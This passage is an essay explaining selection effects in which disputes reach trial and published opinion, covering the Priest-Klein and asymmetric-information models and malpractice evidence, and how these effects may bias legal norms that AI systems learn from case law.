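# Selection effects in litigated and published cases, and what they do to norms learned from case law

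## From dispute to published decision, and why AI researchers look to case law

Court decisions record a small and unusual share of disputes. Most grievances lead to no lawsuit, most lawsuits end before a trial, and many rulings come without written reasons. Anyone who studies the decisions therefore sees a sample that the parties, their lawyers and the judges have already filtered for their own reasons. The resulting difference between the cases one can observe and all cases is a selection effect. Lawyers and economists have studied selection effects in litigation for more than forty years, largely because they distort statistics about who wins in court. The subject now also interests AI researchers, some of whom propose law, including court decisions, as a source from which AI systems could learn what a society allows and forbids.

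In the US federal district courts, 407,379 civil cases (lawsuits, as opposed to criminal prosecutions) ended in the twelve months to September 2025, and 1,681 of them, or 0.4%, reached a trial, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. A residual category of personal-injury claims accounts for 162,125 of the cases but only 115 of the trials, and without it the share rises to about 0.6%. In 1990 the share was 4.3%, according to a long-run table, U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. The previous year's edition from U.S. Courts puts the share between 0.5% and 0.7% in every year from 2021 to 2024, so 2025 was not unusual.

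### How a dispute drops out of view

An employer dismisses a 58-year-old warehouse worker and gives her job to a much younger man. US law forbids most employers to dismiss people because of their age. Whether a court ever rules on this dismissal depends on a long series of decisions, and she makes the earliest ones alone.

The worker first has to suspect that something is wrong. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, call the early steps naming, blaming and claiming: a person sees an experience as an injury, holds someone responsible for it, and asks them for a remedy. If the worker believes the employer's story about falling orders, she won't complain, and nobody will count what may have been an unlawful dismissal.

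If she does blame the employer, she has a grievance, which Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, define as a belief that one is entitled to something that another party controls. She makes a claim when she tells the employer so. If the employer gives her the job back at once, there is no dispute, because by their definition a dispute exists only when the other side rejects a claim in whole or in part. Likewise, a garage that promptly redoes a botched repair when the customer complains has settled a claim without a dispute, and no court has a record of it.

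Miller and Sarat measured how many problems get past each of these steps. Their data came from a January 1980 telephone survey of about 1,000 households in each of five federal judicial districts. Interviewers asked about problems from the previous three years and, for most kinds of problem, screened out those worth less than $1,000. About 42% of households reported at least one. The table gives the number that reached each stage for every 1,000 grievances. A tort is a civil wrong that injures someone, such as careless driving.

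| Type of grievance | Claims | Disputes | Lawyer used | Court filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 718 | 449 | 103 | 50 |
| Tort | 857 | 201 | 116 | 38 |
| Discrimination | 294 | 216 | 29 | 8 |
| Post-divorce | 879 | 765 | 588 | 451 |

A quarrel between former spouses was thus more than fifty times as likely to reach court as a discrimination complaint. This is partly because changes to alimony or visiting rights often require a court order. Tort claims met little resistance, which Miller and Sarat attribute to insurance companies' routines. Most people who believed they had suffered discrimination never asked for anything. Miller and Sarat suggest several reasons that would fit the warehouse worker well: she needs a new job more urgently than redress from the old one, may fear being known as a troublemaker, and may not know whether the law covers what happened to her.

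The five districts were not a random sample of the country, and the figures depend on what people were willing to tell an interviewer. Apart from car accidents, 2.8% of households reported costly damage or injury caused by someone else, but only 0.5% reported that anyone had accused a member of causing any. No one knows how many of the grievances a court would have upheld. The figures are also old, and the exact rates have probably shifted since 1980. The differences between types of problem are more likely to have lasted, because insurers still handle accidents and dismissed workers still need jobs.

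Suppose the worker sues. She is the plaintiff and the employer is the defendant. Her opening document, the complaint, sets out what she says happened and which rules she says the employer broke. The case may leave the court almost immediately if her contract contains an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker. In *Visible to the Court*, a study of federal court opinions that involve AI, Yu and Hutson (2026) found that defendants repeatedly used such clauses to take disputes away from judges.

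If the case stays in court, either side can make a motion, which asks the judge to rule on some point. In a motion to dismiss, the employer argues that the complaint would fail even if every fact it alleges were true. In a later motion for summary judgment, either side can argue that the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to resolve. A ruling for the employer on either motion can end the case, sometimes on a ground that has little to do with why it fired her. Yu and Hutson give the example of *Force v. Facebook*, in which a federal appeals court held that a statute protecting online platforms barred claims over the recommendation of content linked to terrorist attacks. The court never evaluated whether the recommendation algorithm had caused harm, so its decision is not a verdict on the algorithm.

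At any point the two sides may also settle, which means they agree to end the dispute without a judgment (the court's final ruling on the claims). Settlements are often confidential. For the year to September 2025, U.S. Courts lists 10,185 employment civil-rights cases brought under federal law. Of these, 1,839 ended without any action by the court, 6,029 ended before the pretrial stage, in which a judge prepares the case for trial, and 2,219 ended during or after that stage but without a trial. The remaining 98, about 1%, reached trial. The categories do not separate settlements from dismissals, so they do not show how many plaintiffs received money.

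Even a trial may not produce an opinion, which is a judge's written explanation of a ruling. Juries heard 92 of those 98 trials, and a jury normally announces its verdict without reasons, so the worker could win a judgment without any opinion being written. A judge may also write a long opinion on a motion to dismiss in a case that the parties settle a month later. A collection of opinions therefore differs from a collection of trials, and many of the "facts" in it are allegations that the judge assumed for the sake of argument and no one ever proved.

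To shape later cases, a decision must also become a precedent, which courts treat as authority when similar facts or legal questions come up again. Binding precedent comes mostly from appeals, in which the losing side asks a higher court to correct errors in the judgment, usually on the existing record and without hearing the witnesses again. If the worker loses and cannot afford an appeal, the higher court never sees her case. A published opinion is one that a court releases as precedent. An opinion that the court marks as non-precedential counts as unpublished, even if a database holds the full text. Courts differ a good deal in how often they publish.

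### The case for law as a source of norms

AI alignment means specifying how AI systems should act and making them act that way. Developers have mostly relied on human ratings of a model's answers and on guidelines their companies write. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, proposed law as a better target. He argued that a democratic legislature and its courts provide an authoritative way to combine many people's preferences into one answer, which surveys, people's labels for "ethical" situations and developers' beliefs all lack. Researchers can also check whether a model has understood the law correctly by comparing its answer with a court's opinion or, if there isn't one, with the view of legal experts. Nay conceded that law partly reflects who has held political power and is an imperfect summary of what citizens want.

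Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the research on this idea in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*. They define legal alignment as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods, and they divide it into three pathways. The first uses the content of law as the target, so a system that markets a product would refrain from fraudulent claims, as a human seller must. The second uses methods of legal interpretation, such as analogy with earlier cases, to help a system apply a vague instruction to a situation its designers did not foresee. The third uses legal institutions as a blueprint. For instance, the rules that govern an employee who acts for an employer could shape what an AI assistant may do on its user's behalf and when it has to ask permission.

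These pathways depend on decided cases to different degrees. The blueprint pathway probably depends on them least, since the basic structure of an agent's duties does not depend on which disputes reached judgment. The content pathway needs cases wherever a rule uses an open term such as "reasonable care", because the words alone settle very little. The interpretation pathway needs opinions as examples of reasoning, and judges explain their reasoning most fully when a question is difficult.

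Kolt and colleagues list as one advantage of law that it is "concrete, granular, and rooted in real-world contestation". Courts test rules in actual disputes, and as precedents accumulate, the law covers more situations in more detail. Written guidelines for AI models have traditionally been short, with few worked examples, although recent ones are longer. Judge-made law could provide much more guidance on what "respect privacy" requires of a model than a handful of scenarios from a developer.

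The argument is a good one as far as detail goes, but contestation also selects which rules reach court. Courts test a rule when somebody disputes it, has enough at stake to sue, and fails to settle. A rule that nearly everyone understands and follows may generate hardly any decisions, while the detail in case law accumulates around the points where people disagree. Kolt and colleagues hold that law can only be a lower bound for safe and ethical behaviour, since it is silent on many moral questions and encodes a small part of a community's values. That limit concerns what the law covers. Selection adds a separate limit, because decisions give an uneven picture of how the law applies even to conduct it does cover.

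The issue is already practical because, as Kolt and colleagues observe, pre-training datasets contain extensive collections of case law. Pre-training is the stage in which a language model learns from very large amounts of text. They suggest that developers could add more judicial opinions or repeat the existing ones, and they point to alignment methods that guide a system with a store of earlier decisions. The same datasets also contain statutes, treatises and ordinary prose, which may offset some of the imbalance. How much they offset is an empirical question, and the answer may differ depending on how the cases are used.

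### Three things one might learn from cases

A person or a model may read decisions to learn where the line between lawful and unlawful conduct lies, which facts matter and how much, or how common violations are and what people ordinarily do. Selection can ruin the answer to one of these questions while leaving the answer to another almost unaffected.

Negligence law shows why a legal standard may still be learnable when many disputes never reach a decision. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, place negligence disputes on a scale from more care to less. The decision standard is the point at which a court's answer changes from "not liable" to "liable". If courts excuse shops that left a spill on the floor for ten minutes and hold liable those that left it for forty, the standard must fall between the two. Spills of two minutes are missing because no customer sues over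 them, and spills of five hours are missing because the insurer pays at once, but neither would have narrowed the gap. In the best-known model of litigation, which Klerman and Lee review, close cases are more likely to go to trial, which could even concentrate the evidence near the standard, where the learner needs it.

However, if courts make mistakes, or if results depend on facts the opinions omit, near-identical spills will have opposite outcomes and the line will be harder to locate. A learner given only close cases must also infer that five hours is worse than forty minutes. People do this without noticing, but a statistical model does it only if its design or its other training data supply the connection.

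The weight of a fact, meaning how much its presence changes the probability of an outcome, is more easily distorted. Suppose that 200 workers dispute their dismissals. In 100 of the cases, the employer's files contain an email about the worker's age, and a court would find for the worker in 80 of them. In the other 100, which have no such email, the worker would win 20. The email therefore raises the chance of success from 20% to 80%. Now suppose that the employers, who know their own files, settle 75 of the 80 cases they would lose with an email, but only 5 of the 20 they would lose without one. Courts decide the rest. Workers with an email win 5 of 25 decided cases, or 20%, and workers without one win 15 of 95, or about 16%. Anyone who sees only the decided cases would conclude that the email hardly matters, because settlement has reduced the gap in win rates from 60 percentage points to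 about 4.

The numbers in this example are invented, and real employers' settlements may be less lopsided. Opinions raise a further difficulty because the judge who writes one chooses which facts to mention, and a learner cannot weigh the facts left out. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which a large language model decided cases under nearly the same conditions as a group of human judges. It gives several reasons for preferring experimental materials to published case law. Most cases settle or otherwise end without a published opinion, and published opinions omit the factual record and usually some of the parties' written arguments.

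For the frequency of violations and the ordinary run of behaviour, decisions are a poor guide on their own. Yu and Hutson's study gives a sense of how far off they can be. They searched an official repository for federal opinions that use the term "artificial intelligence" in their first ten pages, removed those in which AI was not central to the dispute, and compared the topics of the remaining 559 with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups made up 14.88% of the incidents, while discrimination and bias were the topic of 22 opinions, about 4%. Intellectual property was the topic of 135 opinions, about 24%, and its nearest equivalent among the incidents came to 0.20%. (Yu and Hutson's own comparison uses a smaller base of 469 opinions, which gives 4.69% and 28.79%.)

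These ratios are rough because a single coder matched the two sets of categories, intellectual property has no true counterpart in the incident data, and a database of reported incidents has selection effects of its own. Their direction is still plausible. Discrimination plaintiffs often have to prove intent, which is hard when an opaque algorithm made the decision, whereas a company with a patent has a clear way to sue and the money to do it. An AI model that estimated the harms of AI from federal opinions would therefore give too much weight to patent disputes.

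Lawful behaviour is even harder to recover, because it leaves neither an incident report nor a lawsuit. Miller and Sarat had a related problem, as they could not say whether their rate of grievances was high or low without a count of the dealings that might have gone wrong. This gap can matter for an AI system that has to act among people. Kolt and colleagues note that an autonomous vehicle that obeyed every traffic law might disrupt practices that the public and lawmakers tacitly accept, such as breaking the speed limit in a medical emergency. Court decisions are unlikely to reveal such a practice, because a driver whom nobody stops has no case to bring or defend.

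## Mathematical models of which disputes go to trial

A trial costs both sides money, so a plaintiff and a defendant who expect the same result can usually agree on a settlement that leaves both better off than going to trial. Economic models of litigation therefore treat a trial as a failure to settle. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) attributes this failure to honest error. Both sides estimate the strength of the plaintiff's case, and the plaintiff's estimate is sometimes well above the defendant's. Rival models attribute the failure to private information, which only one side has. Honest error mostly sends close cases to trial, while private information sends the cases that the better-informed side expects to win. A reader of court decisions would therefore learn quite different things from the two samples.

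### The Priest-Klein model

Priest and Klein place every dispute on a line according to how far the defendant's conduct strayed from what the law requires. Klerman, Lee and Liu (2018), in *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, give the example of a car accident on a road with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The dispute's position on the line, y, is the driver's actual speed, and the decision standard, y*, is 30. The court holds the driver liable if y is higher than the standard, and otherwise the driver wins. In the original model the court never makes a mistake. For a spill on a shop floor, y could be the number of minutes the spill was left there.

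Both sides know the standard, but neither knows the driver's true speed, y, exactly. The plaintiff estimates it as yp = y + εp and the defendant as yd = y + εd, where εp and εd are errors. The driver may remember her last glance at the speedometer, while the plaintiff relies on how fast the car looked. The errors are independent of each other and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, which measures their typical size. Since both estimates depend on the true speed, they tend to be high or low together.

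Each side then turns its estimate into a probability that the plaintiff will win. The plaintiff's probability is Pp = Φ((yp − y*)/σ) and the defendant's is Pd = Φ((yd − y*)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A confident defendant therefore has a low Pd. A plaintiff whose estimate falls exactly on the standard, y*, thinks she has a 50% chance of winning.

The rest is arithmetic about money. Let J be the damages, Cp and Cd the two sides' costs of a trial, and Sp and Sd their costs of settling. The plaintiff will accept no less than PpJ − Cp + Sp, which is what she expects from a trial after costs, plus the cost of settling. The defendant will pay no more than PdJ + Cd − Sd. If her minimum is above his maximum, no settlement can satisfy both, and they go to trial. With C for the two trial costs together and S for the two settlement costs, the condition for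 a trial becomes:

Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

Under the Landes-Posner-Gould condition, named after three scholars who developed it in the early 1970s, a dispute goes to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's estimate of it by more than what the parties would save by settling, as a fraction of the damages. Suppose the damages are $90,000 and each side would spend $18,000 on a trial or $3,000 on a settlement. Settling saves the parties $30,000 together, or one third of the damages, so they go to trial only if the plaintiff rates her chances more than 33 percentage points higher than the defendant does. Priest and Klein used the same fraction in their simulations.

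A given disagreement about the facts has a much larger effect near the standard than far from it. Klerman and Lee illustrate this with two sides whose estimates lie one standard deviation apart. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation lower, she puts her chances at 50% and the defendant puts them at 16%, a gap of 34 points. With the invented costs, she would want at least $30,000 and the defendant would offer at most $29,400, so they go to trial. If both estimates were two standard deviations lower, the plaintiff would put her chances at 2.2% and the defendant would put them at 0.1%. The gap would be only about 2 points, and they could easily settle.

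The same thing happens when the defendant is clearly in the wrong. Klerman and colleagues suppose that the driver was actually doing 50 and that each side's estimate is off by 5 miles per hour in its own favour. The driver thinks she was doing 45 and the plaintiff thinks 55, but both speeds are far above 30, so they agree that she will lose and only need to negotiate the amount. If she was doing 30, the driver thinks 25 and the plaintiff thinks 35, so each side expects to win.

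Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, plot the probability of a trial against y. The curve peaks at the standard, falls equally on both sides, and narrows as the parties' estimates improve. With (C − S)/J at one third, the formula gives a trial probability of about 22% for a dispute exactly at the standard, about 4% for one two standard deviations away, and less than 1% at three. Even the closest cases usually settle, because a trial requires the plaintiff to think a plaintiff's win much more likely than the defendant does.

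### What this does to a sample of trials

An invented example shows how much such trial rates can change the mix of cases. Of 10,000 disputes, 8,000 concern lawful conduct and 2,000 concern unlawful conduct. Among all these disputes, 1,600 are doubtful and the rest are clear. The parties take 1% of the clear cases and 20% of the doubtful ones to trial, and the court always decides correctly.

| Type of dispute | Disputes | Trial rate | Trials | Winner |
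|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | Defendant |
| Doubtful but lawful | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | Defendant |
| Doubtful but unlawful | 600 | 20% | 120 | Plaintiff |
| Clearly unlawful | 1,400 | 1% | 14 | Plaintiff |
| Total | 10,000 | 4% | 404 | |

Doubtful cases make up 16% of the disputes but 79% of the trials. Plaintiffs deserve to win 20% of the disputes and do win 33% of the trials. Clearly unlawful conduct, which accounts for one dispute in seven, accounts for about one trial in 29. Someone who took the 404 trials for a fair sample would conclude that the law is usually uncertain and that a third of the people accused of breaking it have done so. Both conclusions would be wrong, even though every one of the 404 judgments was right. (Counting each clear case twenty times as heavily would undo the damage, but only for someone who knew the trial rates.)

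Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* that judges tend to call only a small minority of their cases hard, whereas selection models predict that easy cases settle and hard ones remain. In the paper's own sample of 102,721 civil cases, settlement was most frequent at intermediate levels of predictability, which also fits the simple selection model poorly.

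Part of the explanation may be that the model leaves out rulings on motions. A judge who grants summary judgment in a one-sided case prevents a trial but may still write an opinion. A collection of opinions could therefore contain more clear cases than a collection of trials. If defendants win most of these motions, it would also lean towards clear wins for defendants.

### Five hypotheses and their fate

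Priest and Klein supported their claims with graphs and simulations, and for more than thirty years nobody supplied full proofs. Lee and Klerman provided them in 2016, after distinguishing several hypotheses that readers had tended to treat as one. They left out one hypothesis because they had already argued that it was false in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee 2014).

| Hypothesis | Claim | Result |
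|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | The disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. | Lee and Klerman proved it. |
| Fifty-percent limit | As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the trial win rate approaches 50%. | Lee and Klerman proved it for equal stakes. |
| Fifty-percent bias | The trial win rate is closer to 50% than it would be if every dispute went to trial. | Lee and Klerman showed that it holds only under certain conditions. |
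| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials. | Lee and Klerman proved it for very accurate estimates. |
| No inferences | The trial win rate reveals nothing about the legal standard. | Klerman and Lee refuted it in 2014. |

The fifty-percent limit is the most famous of these and the easiest to misread. Priest and Klein argued that the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% as σ shrinks, not that plaintiffs win half of all trials. As σ shrinks, the parties come to agree on every dispute except those almost exactly on the standard. If disputes are spread smoothly along the line, about as many of these fall just above the standard as just below it. In the example of 10,000 disputes, the band of doubtful cases is still wide enough to hold 1,000 on one side and 600 on the other, so the win rate rises only to 33%.

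Lee and Klerman's proof requires the distribution of disputes to be continuous at the standard. This condition could fail in practice, because people who know a rule often stay just within it. If many drivers hold their speed at 29 mph and few drive at 31, the disputes on the two sides of the standard won't balance until the parties can measure speed to a small fraction of a mile per hour, and they may not balance even then.

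Real litigation is far from the limit, in which parties predict judgments almost perfectly. If they could do that, far more of them would settle. Klerman and Lee put the US settlement rate at around two thirds, since motions dispose of many of the other cases, and report that the rate is often 20% or lower outside the United States. Priest and Klein thought litigation was close to the limit because only about 1% of US cases reached trial, and they inferred that the other 99% settled.

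Away from the limit, whether the fifty-percent bias holds depends on how the disputes are distributed. Lee and Klerman proved that it holds if the distribution is symmetric with a certain kind of single hump, such as a bell curve, and the parties ignore that distribution when they estimate their chances. It can fail for other shapes. Suppose, in another invented example, that 4,000 disputes are clearly lawful, 1,400 doubtful but lawful, 200 doubtful but unlawful and 4,400 clearly unlawful. Plaintiffs deserve to win 46% of these disputes. With the same trial rates as before, they win 84 of 404 trials, or 21%, so selection has moved the win rate away from 50%.

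Stakes are unequal when a judgment would cost the defendant more than it would bring the plaintiff, or the reverse. A manufacturer that loses a case about a defective product may also lose its reputation and face similar suits, while a patent owner whose patent a court declares invalid can no longer sue anyone else over it. In the model, the plaintiff gains αJ from a victory and the defendant loses J, so the condition for a trial becomes αPp − Pd > (C − S)/J. If α is one half and the right-hand side is again one third, even a plaintiff who is certain she will win goes to trial only against a defendant who puts her chances below 17%, compared with 67% when stakes are equal. A defendant with more at stake than the plaintiff therefore settles every case it sees a real danger of losing, and wins most of the trials that remain.

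The no-inferences hypothesis implies that a court could change a rule without any lasting effect on who wins, which would matter most to people who study the law through case outcomes. Klerman and Lee answered in 2014 that selection reduces the effect of a legal change but does not remove it. In the example of 10,000 disputes, suppose that the court adopts a stricter standard, so that the 1,000 disputes that were doubtful but lawful become unlawful. Now 6,000 disputes are clearly lawful, 1,000 doubtful but lawful, 700 doubtful but unlawful and 2,300 clearly unlawful. The share of plaintiffs who deserve to win rises from 20% to 30% across all disputes, but only from 33% to 39% among those that go to trial.

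It is less certain how far a researcher can rely on this. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, calls Klerman and Lee unduly optimistic. He accepts that a pro-plaintiff change raises the win rate under their conditions, but finds those conditions so hard to check that assuming them is little different from assuming that selection causes no problem. Lee and Klerman also mention a version of the model in which a change that favours plaintiffs can lower their win rate. This version requires parties who predict very accurately and know how disputes are distributed. The hypothesis is therefore false as a general statement, but a change in the win rate is weak evidence about the law unless one also knows how the parties settle.

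### When one side knows more

Priest and Klein did not explain how the parties bargain or why they don't share their estimates with each other. The second omission seems serious, because the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same beliefs and know each other's revised estimates cannot keep disagreeing. Lee and Klerman reply that it is unclear what would induce litigants to reveal their estimates truthfully. A plaintiff who admits doubts will get a lower offer. From the mid-1980s, most theorists preferred models that specify what each party knows and who makes the offer.

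In a screening model, the side that lacks information makes a single offer, and the informed side accepts or refuses. Bebchuk (*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, 1984) developed the standard version, in which the defendant knows how likely he is to lose. Shavell (*Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, 1996) simplified the model to two kinds of defendant, which makes numerical examples easy to work through.

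In the earlier invented example of the 200 dismissed workers, half of the employers hold an email that raises the worker's chance of winning from 20% to 80%. Each employer knows whether it has the email, but the worker knows only that half of employers do. Suppose the damages are $100,000, a trial costs each side $10,000, and settling costs nothing.

An employer without an email will pay up to $30,000 to avoid a trial, because it expects a trial to cost $20,000 in damages and $10,000 in costs. An employer with one will pay up to $90,000. If the worker demands $30,000, all the employers accept. If she demands $90,000, the employers with an email accept and the others go to trial, where she can expect $10,000 after her costs. The higher demand gets her $50,000 on average, so she chooses it. All 100 cases with an email settle and the 100 without one go to trial. Workers win 20 of those trials,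 whereas they would have won half if all 200 cases had been tried.

The employers in these trials had good reason to expect to win, so the cases were not close. In Bebchuk's version, which has a continuous range of defendants, those whose chance of losing is above a cutoff settle and the rest go to trial, including those who are almost certain to win. If the plaintiff has the private information instead, the pattern reverses and the strongest claims go to trial.

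The example's trial rate of one half is exaggerated. In a US lawsuit, the employer would also normally have to hand over such an email during discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and the case might settle then. Private information should matter most before discovery, or when the important fact was never written down.

In signalling models, the informed side makes the offer. In Reinganum and Wilde's *Settlement, Litigation, and the Allocation of Litigation Costs* (1986), the plaintiff knows her true losses, and the defendant tries to infer them from her demand. He refuses high demands more often than low ones, which makes it risky for a plaintiff with small losses to claim large ones. Klerman and Lee adapted the model in 2014 to private information about who will win. In their version, the probability of a trial rises gradually with the informed side's chances of winning, without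 a cutoff. By Gelbach's formula for this version, if a trial costs the two sides a fifth of the damages, a defendant with an 80% chance of losing goes to trial 63% of the time, and one with a 20% chance does so 98% of the time. Real trial rates are far lower, but the tilt towards the informed side is the same as in a screening model.

With private information, there is no general reason to expect a win rate of 50%. Hylton (1993), in *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, predicted that plaintiffs would win less than half of trials in fields where defendants are better informed, and more than half where plaintiffs are. Shavell showed that the trial win rate can take any value. In the dismissal example, if the worker's chances rise to 95% with an email and 60% without one, she still does best by making a demand that only employers with an email will accept, and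 workers now win 60% of trials. Shavell also showed that the settled cases could have had any other win rate if they had been tried, so the trial win rate does not limit what share of the settled claims were good.

Gelbach extended this result to parties who are equally well informed and almost perfectly accurate, and who settle by the Landes-Posner-Gould condition. This is consistent with the fifty-percent limit because Lee and Klerman derive the parties' beliefs from noisy estimates of a point on a line, whereas Gelbach starts with the beliefs themselves and allows them to take many more forms. The limit therefore holds for Priest and Klein's model of a dispute, but Gelbach's result suggests that the model is less general than it looks.

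Most of these models begin once a dispute exists, but *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation* (Hylton, 2000) begins earlier, when people decide whether to take the care the law requires. In the model, a defendant knows whether he took care, while a plaintiff knows only how common taking care is. Careless defendants settle more often than careful ones, so careful defendants are overrepresented at trial. A rise in wrongful findings of liability can even reduce plaintiffs' win rate, because it may lead careless defendants to settle more often, leaving a higher proportion of careful ones at trial.

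In Hylton's model, disputes reach judgment only when some people take care and others don't. When everyone takes care, defendants make low offers and plaintiffs accept them. When no one does, a defendant can't pass himself off as careful, so he has to pay what the claim is worth. If this is roughly right, the absence of decisions about a rule could mean that everyone follows it or that everyone ignores it, and a reader can't tell which from the court record alone.

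### When both sides know something

One side rarely knows everything relevant while the other knows nothing. Klerman and colleagues point out that a dismissed employee may know more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer more about how her work compared with that of others. Each can also find out some of what the other knows. Their model therefore keeps Priest and Klein's line and the two noisy estimates, but adds explicit bargaining and lets the parties learn from each other's offers.

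In the first version, the plaintiff makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand. A plaintiff with discouraging evidence asks for so little that any defendant would rather pay than go to trial, so most weak cases settle. Very strong cases settle too, because the defendant's own evidence tells him that he will probably lose. The cases that go to trial are mainly those near the legal standard, with more on the plaintiff's side of it than on the defendant's. When each side's trial costs equal a third of the damages, plaintiffs win between 55% and 80% of trials, depending on how often the court makes mistakes and how aggressive the demands are. If the defendant makes the offer instead, he has the advantage. If each side is equally likely to make the offer, and their costs and the court's error rates are also balanced, plaintiffs win 50% of trials.

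Close cases therefore remain the most likely to reach trial in this model, while the win rate depends on who has the bargaining power. Klerman and colleagues also examine sealed bidding, in which each side gives a secret figure to a third party and the case settles at the average if the figures overlap. Close cases are again the most likely to go to trial when the two sides bargain equally hard, but the result is less predictable when one side is more aggressive.

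In nearly all of these models, trials are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018) proposed an exception in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, prompted by New York data in which settlements and judgments looked much alike. The disagreement over which disputes reach trial is harder to resolve, although the theories make different predictions. Waldfogel notes in *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation* that if honest error causes trials, the win rate should approach 50% as trials become rarer. If private information causes them, the win rate should approach 0% or 100%, because only the most confident informed parties would still refuse to settle.

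### What each answer means for learning the rule

Suppose first that Priest and Klein are right. Trials then cluster around the standard, where a learner needs them, as with the spills on the shop floor. But small errors are also most likely to change the outcome in close cases. If a court finds that a driver was doing 31 miles per hour and is wrong by two, she may have been within the limit, whereas the same error at 50 would not affect the result. A learner who sees mostly close cases may therefore conclude that courts apply the rule erratically, even if they are entirely consistent in the clear cases that seldom reach trial.

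If private information decides which cases go to trial, the tried cases may all fall on one side of the line between conduct that courts usually excuse and conduct for which they usually find liability. For example, if defendants know their chances and everyone with more than a 40% chance of losing settles, the trials include no conduct that would make liability more likely than not. A model trained on these trials could score well by always answering "not liable", and it would have to extrapolate to judge worse conduct. If plaintiffs held the private information instead, the trials would include too little conduct that courts excuse, and a model trained on them would find liability too often.

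Private information can also completely hide how much a fact matters. In the screening version of the dismissal example, no case with an email goes to trial, so no statistical method can estimate the email's weight from the decisions alone. A learner would need another source, such as the text of the statute or a judge's remark that such an email would have changed the result.

The trial win rate is little help in telling whether a sample of tried cases consists of close cases or extreme ones. In a model by Friedman and Wittman, which Klerman and colleagues review, each side has independent information and plaintiffs win half of the trials whether litigation is cheap or expensive. The trials are close cases when litigation is expensive and extreme cases when it is cheap, but in the extreme cases the hopeless claims happen to balance the very strong ones. A better clue may be who could see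 the important facts before the trial. After a collision on a public road, both sides can usually question the same witnesses and examine the same damage, so most trials are likely to be close cases. After an operation that went wrong, the surgeon may know much more than the patient, and cases involving the worst mistakes probably settle.

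## Tried and settled disputes compared

A settled case normally has no verdict to compare with those in tried cases, so few researchers have tested the models of selection directly. Medical malpractice claims can still be compared, because insurers keep a file on each one, including those that never reach court, and a doctor can read the file years later and judge whether the treatment was at fault.

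### Malpractice claims

*Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined a random sample of 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. Physicians spent an average of 1.6 hours reviewing each file. They decided whether the patient had suffered an injury and, if so, rated how likely it was that a medical error had caused it, from 1 (little or no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain). The study counted a score of 4 or more as an error. The table covers the 1,404 claims that involved an injury and a judgment about error.

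| | Error | No error |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 889 | 515 |
| Claims that went to a verdict | 91 (10%) | 117 (23%) |
| Verdicts for the patient | 39 (43%) | 11 (9%) |
| Payments among claims resolved out of court | 614 (77%) | 134 (34%) |

Malpractice claims that did not involve a medical error were more than twice as likely to reach a verdict as those that did. Errors were present in 67% of the claims that ended out of court but only 44% of those that went to a verdict. Klerman and Lee call this comparison perhaps the best test of whether trials are a random sample of disputes. The difference would be expected if doctors and their insurers know more than patients do about what went wrong. But it could also result from unequal stakes, since doctors have reputations to protect, and the figures are consistent with either explanation.

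Someone who read only the verdicts would correctly learn that an error matters, since patients won 43% of the verdicts in cases with an error and 9% in cases without one. They would also conclude that patients harmed by an error usually get nothing, although 73% of those who made a claim received a payment.

Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, found that a trial verdict was the strongest predictor that a claim with merit would go unpaid. They suggest that patients harmed by errors do badly before juries. Selection could produce the same result if insurers settle the claims with the clearest evidence and leave the more doubtful ones to juries. Figures from Japan, where no jury hears civil cases, make the selection explanation more plausible. *Characteristics and trends of medical malpractice claims in Japan* reports that patients won 24% of 4,734 judgments between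 2006 and 2021, close to the 21% of verdicts that patients won in the US sample. The comparison is loose, because the Japanese claims may have been weaker to begin with.

The physicians who reviewed the US files knew how each claim had ended. Since patients lost most of the trials, this knowledge may have made the tried claims look weaker than they were and exaggerated the gap between 10% and 23%. When a second physician reviewed a tenth of the files, the two reviewers agreed only moderately about errors, and least of all about missed or delayed diagnoses. However, leaving out every claim that the first reviewer had called close barely changed the comparison.

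A 1996 Harvard study concluded that the merits of a malpractice claim do not affect whether it settles. *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements* reviews two decades of research and finds that the evidence as a whole contradicts this, with weak claims faring worst and toss-ups doing better. The insurers' files are consistent with this finding, as the share of claims that received a payment rose at every step of the reviewers' scale, from 19% at the bottom to 84% at the top.

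### Verdicts in cases that had already settled

In thirteenth-century England, the victim of a crime or a relative often prosecuted it privately and could settle with the accused. Early in the century, judges respected these settlements. Later they began to ask juries for a verdict even when the parties had settled. For a time the parties probably did not expect this and kept settling as before, so the juries' verdicts show how the settled cases would have ended at trial. Klerman (2012), in *The Selection of 13th‐Century Disputes for Litigation*, used this period to compare settled cases with tried ones. He used data on more than 1,200 prosecutions from 14 counties, which Klerman (2001) released as *Private Prosecutions of Crime in England, 1194-1294*.

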